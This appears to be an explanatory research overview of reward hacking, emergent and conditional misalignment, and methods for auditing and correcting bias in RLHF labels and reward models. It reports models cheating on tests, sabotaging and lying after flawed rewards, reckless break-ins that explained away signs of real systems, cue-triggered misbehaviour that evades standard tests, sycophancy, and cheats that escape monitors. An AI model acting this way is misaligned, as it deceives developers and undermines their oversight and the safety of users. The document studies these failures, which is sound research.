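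MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on nearly every task. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict warnings against cheating had the opposite effect. The rewards still favoured cheating, and the warned models ended up far more misaligned than models that had permission to cheat. Adding a strict warning to a training environment that rewards cheating may therefore make misalignment worse.

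Recontextualisation is a related method from Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025). The model first writes its answers under a prompt that discourages the shortcut, so relatively few of them use it. The training program then replaces that prompt with one that permits the shortcut, and trains the model as if it had written the answers in response to the new prompt. The model therefore practises behaving well even when it has permission not to. Azarbal and colleagues report that the method reduced cheating on faulty tests, lying to users and sycophancy without correcting the faulty rewards.

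Both methods require the developer to know roughly what the unwanted behaviour will be before writing the prompt. That is easy for test-cheating, which developers already expect, but OpenAI would not have thought to write an instruction about goblins.

### Misbehaviour that appears only with certain cues

A model can also look repaired when it isn't. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting and two more common remedies: diluting bad examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. All three greatly reduced emergent misalignment on the usual test questions, often to zero. When the researchers changed the questions to resemble the bad training examples, the misbehaviour came back. They call this conditional misalignment.

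In the simplest experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes and always contained a poisonous ingredient, while the other recipes were normal. When asked "How do I make a quick buck?", the model gave no misaligned answers. When asked how to make one in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate was 8.7% for prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and zero for prompts about being bored on a road trip.

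Next, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. They then asked eight general questions, 100 times each, both in the normal way and with an instruction to put the answer inside a piece of Python code. The instruction is harmless, but it looks a little like the insecure training examples.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
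|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training mix, the models showed almost no misbehaviour on the normal questions. In the Python format, cutting that share from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour by less than three percentage points, and models still misbehaved when the share was only 5%.

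A plausible reason is that the two kinds of example were easy to tell apart, so the model could learn to behave well in conversations and badly around code. More conversations would then strengthen only the good behaviour in conversations. Training on the conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, did not solve the problem either. Some models still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code, even after training on 10,000 good conversations.

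After inoculation prompting, the models behaved well on standard questions, but the inoculation prompt itself became a cue for misbehaviour. This is expected, since the method teaches the model to misbehave when it sees that prompt. Harmless prompts of a similar form had the same effect, even when they meant the opposite, which is more worrying. A developer who adds an instruction to be honest could therefore make the model less honest if the wording resembles the inoculation prompt.

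A large developer would probably see milder effects than these, because most of the experiments used fixed examples written by another model or by a program, with no written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs, which usually include its reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on the models' own outputs, or included reasoning in the examples, conditional misalignment tended to be lower but did not disappear. The remedies are still worth using, since they also lowered the rate of misbehaviour when the cues were present. But they make a good score on standard tests less reassuring, because the tests may not contain the cue that triggers the misbehaviour.

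### Keeping the cheating in a removable part

Many developers use a monitor to detect cheating during training and subtract reward when it finds some. But monitors make errors too, and training with this penalty favours the kinds of cheating they miss.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, use the monitor differently. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from the cheats the monitor detects, but only by changing a separate set of adjustable numbers, which they delete after training. In their experiments, the deletion also removed cheats the monitor had missed, while the model kept what it had learned about the intended task.

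If this holds up, the method lets developers benefit from the way habits spread. What the separate part learns from obvious cheats presumably covers subtler ones too, so removing that part removes them as well. So far Hu and colleagues have tried the method only with small models and simple monitors.

### How far the results apply to ordinary training

Ordinary training contains flawed environments. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month because its reviewers could no longer keep up with new ones. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from the automatic monitors, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

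Like the goblins, another rewarded habit spread to new tasks during ordinary training, without anyone setting up an experiment to make it happen. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned this in environments whose prompts did mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Neither the notes nor the goblins involved sabotage or deception of the kind MacDiarmid and colleagues saw.

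The link between flawed rewards and serious incidents is much less certain. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the break-ins by its models. It later assessed four such incidents and identified two faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that it was attacking real systems rather than a simulation. Investigators searched the training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but didn't become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it.

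This is consistent with the experiment with 80 flawed environments, which mainly produced something like recklessness, but it means that nobody has traced either fault in the real incidents to particular rewards. Anthropic also found that adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning, so the effect of a flawed reward depends partly on the rest of the model's training.

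Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in 25 scenarios from the testing company Gray Swan, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures don't measure whether cheating spreads to other behaviour, but they make it unlikely that one estimate of the danger would fit every developer.

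Developers may also miss the spread because their tests leave out the situations where it appears. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic later built a simulation of such an exercise. In it, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

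## Detecting bias in labels and reward models

Misbehaviour in a finished model is a late sign of bad labels, and tests often miss it. Developers can look for bias earlier by testing raters while they work, analysing the comparisons they produce, and probing the reward model before training a policy against it.

### Testing the raters

A developer can mix extra items into raters' ordinary work. The cheapest are repeats, where a rater judges the same pair again after enough time to forget it. The developer then measures how often the two choices match. A rater who slips at random on 10% of pairs will match on about 82% of them, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Ghafouri and colleagues found their contradictory ratings through repeats. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will match every time, so a high match rate is no evidence against bias.

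Swapping the order of the answers shows whether raters favour a position on the screen. If they pick the left-hand answer 55% of the time over many pairs in random order, being on the left is worth about 0.2 points of reward. Random order turns this bias into harmless noise, but if the software always puts the newer model's answer on the left, that model gets the bonus. Swapping can't reveal a preference for anything in the text, because the text moves with the answer.

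Rewording an item or its instructions shows whether the phrasing affects raters' choices. The developer should compare each rater's two answers as well as the averages, since individual changes can cancel out. Someone also has to judge whether the two wordings mean the same thing. If they wrongly decide that they do, raters who respond to the difference in meaning will look inconsistent.

Of these checks, only items with known answers can expose a mistake all the raters share, because they compare raters with the truth instead of with one another. The items need to test for the mistakes raters are likely to make. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers nearly always marked down mismatched answers but overlooked errors in confident ones. A better set would include pairs in which the wrong answer sounds confident and pairs in which the right one does. If raters chose wrongly on 35% of the first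 kind and 8% of the second (invented figures), the developer would have found a bias towards confidence. Each rater's score is imprecise, since a rater who is right 80% of the time will often score between 70% and 90% on 20 items. This check also can't be used for questions that have no known answer, such as which of two poems is better.

### Working conditions that affect many raters

A rater's judgment may also change during a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for what they call rater state bias, in which stress or distressing material changes what raters prefer. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in such a state, and it raises their chance of choosing some kind of answer by δ, the recorded preference for that kind of answer rises by f · δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, which a reward model would learn as a bonus of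 about 0.12 points.

Shared conditions also make the labels less informative. If raters work in groups of n and their judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, then N raters are worth only

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 is worth about 48. The correlation doesn't make the bias larger, but it makes its size harder to estimate. These values are illustrations, and nobody has measured ρ directly among the people who compare answers for RLHF.

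The audit needs timestamped labels, preferably with rater IDs. An auditor looks for preferences that drift during a session, change after a run of distressing prompts, or change for many raters at once when a vendor alters its rules. If the drift disappears once the auditor accounts for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis is weaker.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour answers that immediately validate a person's feelings and delay advice. Outsiders rarely have rater records, but they can look for this pattern in a model's answers. The protocol uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each. If developers simply made a model warmer, it should validate feelings more on every kind of prompt, whereas rater state bias should show up mainly on the distressing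 ones.

Rater state bias is so far only a plausible hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the framework on real rater data. They plan a pilot on three training stages of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, but it would only check whether their measurements are reliable and can distinguish the kinds of prompt. It could not show that the raters' state caused anything. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

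### Comparing choices with named features

After labels are collected, an auditor can list features that might have influenced the raters and measure how well each one predicts their choices. The simplest way is to count how often raters chose the answer with the feature when the other answer lacked it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset that many public reward models train on. Raters chose the answer with list-style formatting 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time.

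Counting how often answers with lists are chosen can't separate a preference for lists from the possibility that those answers were better. Separating the two takes a regression that includes the right features, as Sharma and colleagues' did with 23. In a small audit with invented numbers, two datasets each contain 1,000 pairs of a longer and a shorter answer, and experts have checked which answers are correct.

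| Which answer is correct | Dataset A: longer answer chosen | Dataset B: longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer one | 360 of 400 (90%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |
| Both or neither | 200 of 400 (50%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Only the shorter one | 20 of 200 (10%) | 85 of 300 (28%) |
| All pairs | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |

Raters chose the longer answer 58% of the time in both datasets, but only the raters in dataset B favour length itself. An auditor has to control for correctness to see this. In dataset A, raters show no preference for length when the answers are equally correct. They chose longer answers more often because those were more often right. In dataset B, raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time even when both answers are equally correct. A regression would give length a bonus of about 0.41 points there, compared with 1.33 points for being correct.

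Only the developer of dataset B has a reason to correct the labels or retrain the raters. Dataset A still carries some risk, because a reward model that can't detect correctness may learn to reward length instead.

The result depends on who checked the answers. If the auditor had used the raters' own opinions of correctness, and long answers had seemed more correct to them, controlling for those opinions would have hidden some of the bias. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of pairs. With 400 equally correct pairs, chance alone would rarely move the figure more than 5 points from 50%, so 60% is convincing, but it wouldn't be with only 40 pairs.

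### Finding features that nobody listed

An auditor who checks only a list of suspected biases will miss any that aren't on it. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find features automatically. They turn each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few features. They allow it 32 features per dataset, with about four in use for any pair.

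The features are only numbers at this stage. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in plain words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop any feature whose description doesn't match its values. Finally, they fit

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

where z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in length, and β is the feature's effect on the choice.

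The researchers applied this to seven datasets. The table shows some of the effects, measured as the change in an answer's chance of being chosen when the answers are equally long.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
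| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these preferences conflict. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes the datasets may train on contradictory signals.

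The most worrying case was the refusals in Chatbot Arena. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest values, they found that the rejected answer was usually an appropriate refusal of a toxic request, while the chosen one often contained unsafe content. They then reversed the labels of 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that the method had found the labels responsible for the low safety score.

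The sustainability result shows why someone has to read the examples. In these pairs, sustainability had nothing to do with the question. Without reading them, one could mistake the result for hostility to environmentalism, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The raters may have been right every time, but a reward model could still learn to mark the subject down where it is relevant.

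Movva and colleagues' features achieve about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss a good part of what influences raters. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings probably don't capture correctness. The method would therefore not detect raters' acceptance of false answers stated confidently. It also can't detect a preference for a trait if the two answers being compared never differ in that trait. For example, if every answer in a dataset flatters the user, nobody can tell from the raters' choices whether they like flattery.

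*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that prompts language models to compress a dataset into readable principles. Movva and colleagues report that their own method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including unsafe ones in Chatbot Arena that the earlier method missed.

### Testing a reward model with rewritten answers

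Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on labels held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this check can't reveal a bias if the same raters supplied both the training labels and the held-back ones.

A more direct test is to score two answers that differ in only one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For example, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. A model tends to make other changes when it rewrites, such as polishing the grammar, so they left out the original and compared the two rewritten versions.

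Each feature had 100 questions, and three people judged each pair. The researchers tested four public reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. They measured skew, which is how often a model preferred the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differed from the human majority's. The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%, and they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall.

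Lists had the largest skew but were not the worst bias, because people liked them too. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs with lists, but on more than 50% of those with jargon or vagueness. The commercial judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Miscalibration can also mislead. The reward models chose flattery slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Two judges who each tossed a coin would disagree on about half the pairs without either being biased. Each pair also had only three human votes, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human verdicts. An auditor therefore needs both skew, which shows whether the model favors a feature such as flattery more than people do, and miscalibration, which shows how often the model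 and people choose different answers.

Across all the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models exaggerate slight patterns in their training data. This is plausible, but the people who judged the rewritten pairs hadn't labelled Skywork, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

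Shapira and colleagues used the same idea to measure the reward gap for sycophancy. The method works well for any feature that a rewriter can add or remove cleanly, but it tests only the features someone chose. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used only single questions in English, so their results would not show a bias that develops over a long conversation.

### Measuring what a reward model rewards

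Auditors can also work with ordinary answers instead of rewritten ones. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in all 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was supposed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were things that a model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted

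reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of (β × feature),

where each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. They call β the feature's imprint, the number of points it adds when everything else stays the same.

The study compared two small public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Both had trained on other comparison data, but only the second had also trained on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, on a scale that runs from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF had mostly worked as intended, though eloquent answers still received higher rewards.

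The later model gave the higher score to the answer that the rater had rejected in 26% of pairs, even though it had trained on those very pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier model had agreed with the rater and the later one did not. (The paper's abstract ties the 26% to cases where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the raters, but the calculation covers the whole dataset.)

If raters pick the better answer 74% of the time, a reward model that always scores the better answer higher will disagree with 26% of their labels, so it would be wrong to read the 26% disagreement as an error rate. GPT-4 Turbo's labels give some support to this explanation. Among the pairs it could tell apart, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater in 86% of those where both reward models also agreed with the rater, but in only 34% of those where both disagreed. Either many of the human labels in that second group are wrong, or all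 three models misjudge what is helpful and harmless in the same way.

The audit can't determine which, because it uses one language model to check another. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that this risks circularity, and they found that some feature labels changed when a different model assigned them. GPT-4 Turbo also rated 73% of the pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness, which suggests that raters often had little basis for choosing.

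Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only positivity had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected one rose by about 13%.

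### Why an audit needs a reference or a suspicion

Most of these methods require the auditor to name the feature in advance. OpenAI found the goblins early only because a researcher had noticed a few and asked for a count. Sparse autoencoders loosen this requirement. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes using them in a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find which features raise or lower the reward.

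But an auditor can't tell from a list of features which ones are mistakes. A preference for headings may be a bias or good sense, depending on the question. To decide, the auditor needs something more trustworthy than the labels, such as an expert's check. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the majority vote of three crowdworkers, which is reasonable for jargon, since they have to read it, but would be a poor reference for facts that crowdworkers tend to get wrong.

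Even when nobody can establish the truth, an audit can show that a reward model favours some feature more than people do, or that two groups of raters disagree, but not who is right.

### Correct labels with a misleading tag

A model trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong thing. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, all correctly labeled. The questions had "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others, to imitate the quality scores and other notes that can end up in training data.

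When Jia and Wu moved the high tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained without tags chose it 12% to 16% of the time in the matching runs. A nonsense word, "Florp", worked as well as "Reward". In a separate test, telling two of the models to ignore the tag made almost no difference.

Inspecting the labels here would reveal no errors. The tagged option is always the correct one in the training data, so no analysis of that data, including a regression, can show whether a model will follow the tag or choose the correct answer. A standard test without tags wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly.

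Models can learn to follow a tag even if it is sometimes wrong in training. On maths questions converted to multiple choice, models went from mostly ignoring a misleading tag to mostly following it once the tag was right in roughly 86% to 94% of training examples. The ordinary test would have revealed the problem on these questions, because accuracy without tags fell to between 32% and 41% after training with a perfectly reliable tag, compared with 81% to 87% when the tag was right only half the time.

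Jia and Wu recommend testing the trained model on the same questions with the tag removed and with the tag on a wrong option, keeping everything else fixed. The developer records the model's accuracy in both cases and how often it chooses the tagged option.

The experiment used artificial tags and small models, and nobody has measured how common such tags are in real training data. Some of the effect may not come from training on tagged questions, since a model fine-tuned only on general instructions, with no tagged questions, followed the misleading tag 59.7% of the time. The test is still easy to run, and it requires less guesswork than a search for biases in raters, because a developer can list every field that appears in a model's input and try moving each one.

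## Correcting for bias after the labels are collected

A developer who finds bias in a set of labels may still want to use them, because collecting new ones is slow and expensive. To correct the labels, the developer has to work out what the raters would have chosen without the bias, which requires information beyond the choices they made.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose Ann drinks tea every morning, although she could have coffee. Two descriptions fit her behaviour equally well:

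- Ann prefers tea and always chooses what she prefers.
- Ann prefers coffee and always chooses the opposite of what she prefers.

Watching her for another ten years would not help, because both descriptions predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the general case. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and so includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). If −p is the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, then

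(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A person whose aims and planning are both reversed therefore acts exactly like the original person. Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second description of Ann, because the reversed version is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some absurd descriptions are simpler than the true one, such as that Ann wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake. The true description would have to include all her biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, since nobody can write down the true description and measure its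 length.

To correct for bias, a developer has to assume something about what people want or how they err. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, which rules out the reversed Ann. A developer can also assume that errors take a particular form, such as a fondness for long answers, and estimate only their size. Or the developer can trust a few labels completely and compare the rest with them. Observation alone can't confirm any of these assumptions, and a correction may be wrong if its assumption is wrong.

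### How much a wrong model of people matters

No model of human error will be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much this inaccuracy worsens rewards inferred from demonstrations. In this method, a program watches a person perform a task and finds the reward that best explains the person's actions.

When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a program can in the worst case infer a badly wrong reward even if the person differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation. But the proof relies on a person who behaves bizarrely, departing from the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver might be especially likely to steer at 31.7 degrees but not at 31.6.

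Hong and colleagues get a much better result by assuming that choices respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if a higher reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, an even higher one must never make vanilla more likely again. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between the person and the model,

where c is larger when the probabilities of the person's actions depend more sharply on the reward. Halving the model's error halves this limit. The limit can still be too high to be useful. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and a person whose discount factor is 0.9 when the model assumes 0.95, their formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 100.

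The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In a moon-landing game, simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. The researchers also recorded 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a policy to imitate them. In every case, a small error in the model of the person led to a small error in the reward. But the program had to infer only one unknown number in each task. In the test with real players, the researchers improved the model of the player by blending it with the imitation policy, which is easier than finding out how people err.

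The default model, which treats irrational people as merely noisy, can be far from the truth. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this assumption reduced the accuracy of the inferred reward far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes only noise infers that the distant reward is not much larger.

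### Estimating each rater's error rates

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) describe a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing any right answers. A program first estimates the raters' error rates by treating the majority vote as correct. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each label is correct, uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

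Suppose Bea, Carl and Dina mark 100 answers as right or wrong, and both kinds are equally common. They all agree on 45 answers. Bea alone disagrees with the other two on 13, Carl alone on 21 and Dina alone on 21. Judged by the majority vote, Bea is right 87% of the time and the others 79%. If each rater is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, the odds that Bea is right when she disagrees with both of the others are

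(0.87 / 0.13) × (0.21 / 0.79)² ≈ 0.47,

which is a chance of 32%. The majority vote had put it at zero. The program updates everyone's error rates with these new probabilities and starts again. With these votes, it eventually puts Bea's accuracy at 90% and the others' at 70%. Bea is then 62% likely to be right when she disagrees with both, so the program overrules the majority on all 13 answers. The full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake.

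The votes would fit just as well if Bea were right 10% of the time, the others 30%, and every final label were reversed. This is the same problem as the reversed Ann. Starting from the majority vote avoids it by assuming that most raters are usually right. The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If Carl and Dina both fall for confidently stated falsehoods, the program will treat their agreement as evidence of skill and give their votes more weight.

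Dawid and Skene applied the method to anaesthetists' assessments of whether patients were fit for surgery. The errors were real rather than simulated, but there were no true answers against which to measure how much accuracy improved.

### A bias term for each rater

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, correct for a bias that raters share, as long as the developer can name the attribute they favour. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

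P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ · (δ(A) − δ(B))).

Here δ is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if not, and θₖ is the bonus rater k gives the attribute. The method trains the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does, and learns the bonuses at the same time. After training, it keeps only the policy.

The bonus changes how much the policy learns from each choice. Suppose a rater gives long answers a bonus of 1 point, and the policy does not yet favour either the long or the short answer in a pair. Ordinary DPO would give either choice a weight of 0.5. With the bonus, a choice of the long answer gets a weight of 0.27, because the rater's bias partly explains it, and a choice of the short answer gets 0.73.

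Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine how biased raters are relative to one another, if their comparisons overlap enough, but not how biased they are as a group. If every rater's bonus for the attribute rose by a point and the reward for the attribute fell by a point, the predicted votes would be exactly the same. The developer therefore has to decide how common the attribute should be. By default, the method keeps it about as common as it was in the starting model, which preserves any bias already there. The developer can instead set a target, such as using men's and women's names equally often.

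They tested the method on planted and natural bias. For the planted bias, they signed each answer with a name and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured names associated with women and with Black people. For the natural bias, they used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 real raters tended to choose longer answers. The table gives the probability of each kind of name and the average answer length in tokens when all raters share a single bonus.

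| Attribute | Model size | Starting model | After DPO | After BA-DPO | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names (planted) | 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% | 89% |
| Women's names (planted) | 8 billion | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 95% |
| Black-associated names (planted) | 0.5 billion | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% | 81% |
| Black-associated names (planted) | 8 billion | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% | 93% |
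| Length (natural) | 0.5 billion | 289 | 385 | 341 | 45% |
| Length (natural) | 8 billion | 310 | 378 | 344 | 50% |

The results for length are harder to judge because nobody knows the right length, so the researchers checked how well each policy predicted new labels. After DPO, the smaller model's accuracy was about 13 points higher on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 2 points or less, which suggests that it removed most of the raters' preference for length from the model.

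Using a separate bonus for each rater hardly changed the trained policy, because the policy can learn only the bias that raters share. The bonuses did show which simulated raters were most biased, which could help a developer decide whom to retrain.

### Raters with different aims

BA-DPO lets raters differ only in how much they favour the named attribute, but real raters may also want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as whether a rater was judging helpfulness or safety. They show that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

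Suppose a user asks a risky question, and the dataset contains a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. Sixty per cent of raters care most about helpfulness and rank the three responses in that order. The other 40% care most about safety and rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

| Answer | Wins against the full answer | Wins against the cautious answer | Wins against the refusal | Average |
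|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If every pair of answers appears equally often, the reward model will rank the cautious answer first, then the full answer, then the refusal. No rater ranks them this way, and most raters prefer the full answer to the cautious one. Without refusals in the dataset, the full answer would come first, so the order of the full and cautious answers depends on whether the developer included refusals. The cautious answer may well be a good compromise, but the reward model would rank it first without anyone having decided that it should.

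Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range may mean that raters are judging by different standards, and the developer can then avoid answers that some raters would score very badly. They tried this on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, so the conflicting standards were already in the data. The method made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

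### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

Some errors affect only certain questions. In a famous experiment, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most then judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to detect choices like this and reduce their effect on the reward model:

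P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(w · (r(A) − r(B))), where w = σ(k · (t − D)).

D is the detector's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The developer sets the threshold t and the steepness k. With t at 0.5 and k at 10 (invented values), a choice with D = 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets about 0.98. Because D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, a correct answer to the Linda question keeps nearly full weight.

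For the main test, the researchers took about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases and deliberately marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A model trained on these labels in the usual way answered correctly 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. Training with the new weights raised accuracy to 67.6%. When the labels were split evenly between right and biased answers, accuracy was 47.9% with ordinary training and 82.7% with the new weights.

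These gains depended on the detector's accuracy. It was more than 85% accurate on 21 of the biases, and results on each of those improved by more than 80 points over ordinary training. On four others, it did little better than guessing, and results improved by at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the detector's judgments were systematically backwards, and reversed them. Every pair contained one right answer and one biased answer, so a detector that recognised the biased one could almost have relabelled the data by itself. With real raters, an answer can be partly right, and raters may have good reasons for choices that look biased.

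### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer who can measure an unwanted feature can also subtract a penalty for it from the reward, as Shapira and colleagues do for agreement. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a penalty of λ · S, where S is a sycophancy score from a linear probe. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the reward model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes before it outputs a reward. They trained the probe on answers labelled as sycophantic or not, then set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward.

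In the test, a language model commented on 300 poems after the user said "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing. The researchers measured how often the comments were more positive after each statement than after no statement. The difference between the "like" and "dislike" rates is zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for one that always follows it. The bias occurred naturally in a publicly available reward model, which picked the best of up to 32 comments. As the number of comments to pick from grew, the chosen ones became more sycophantic without the penalty and less sycophantic with it.

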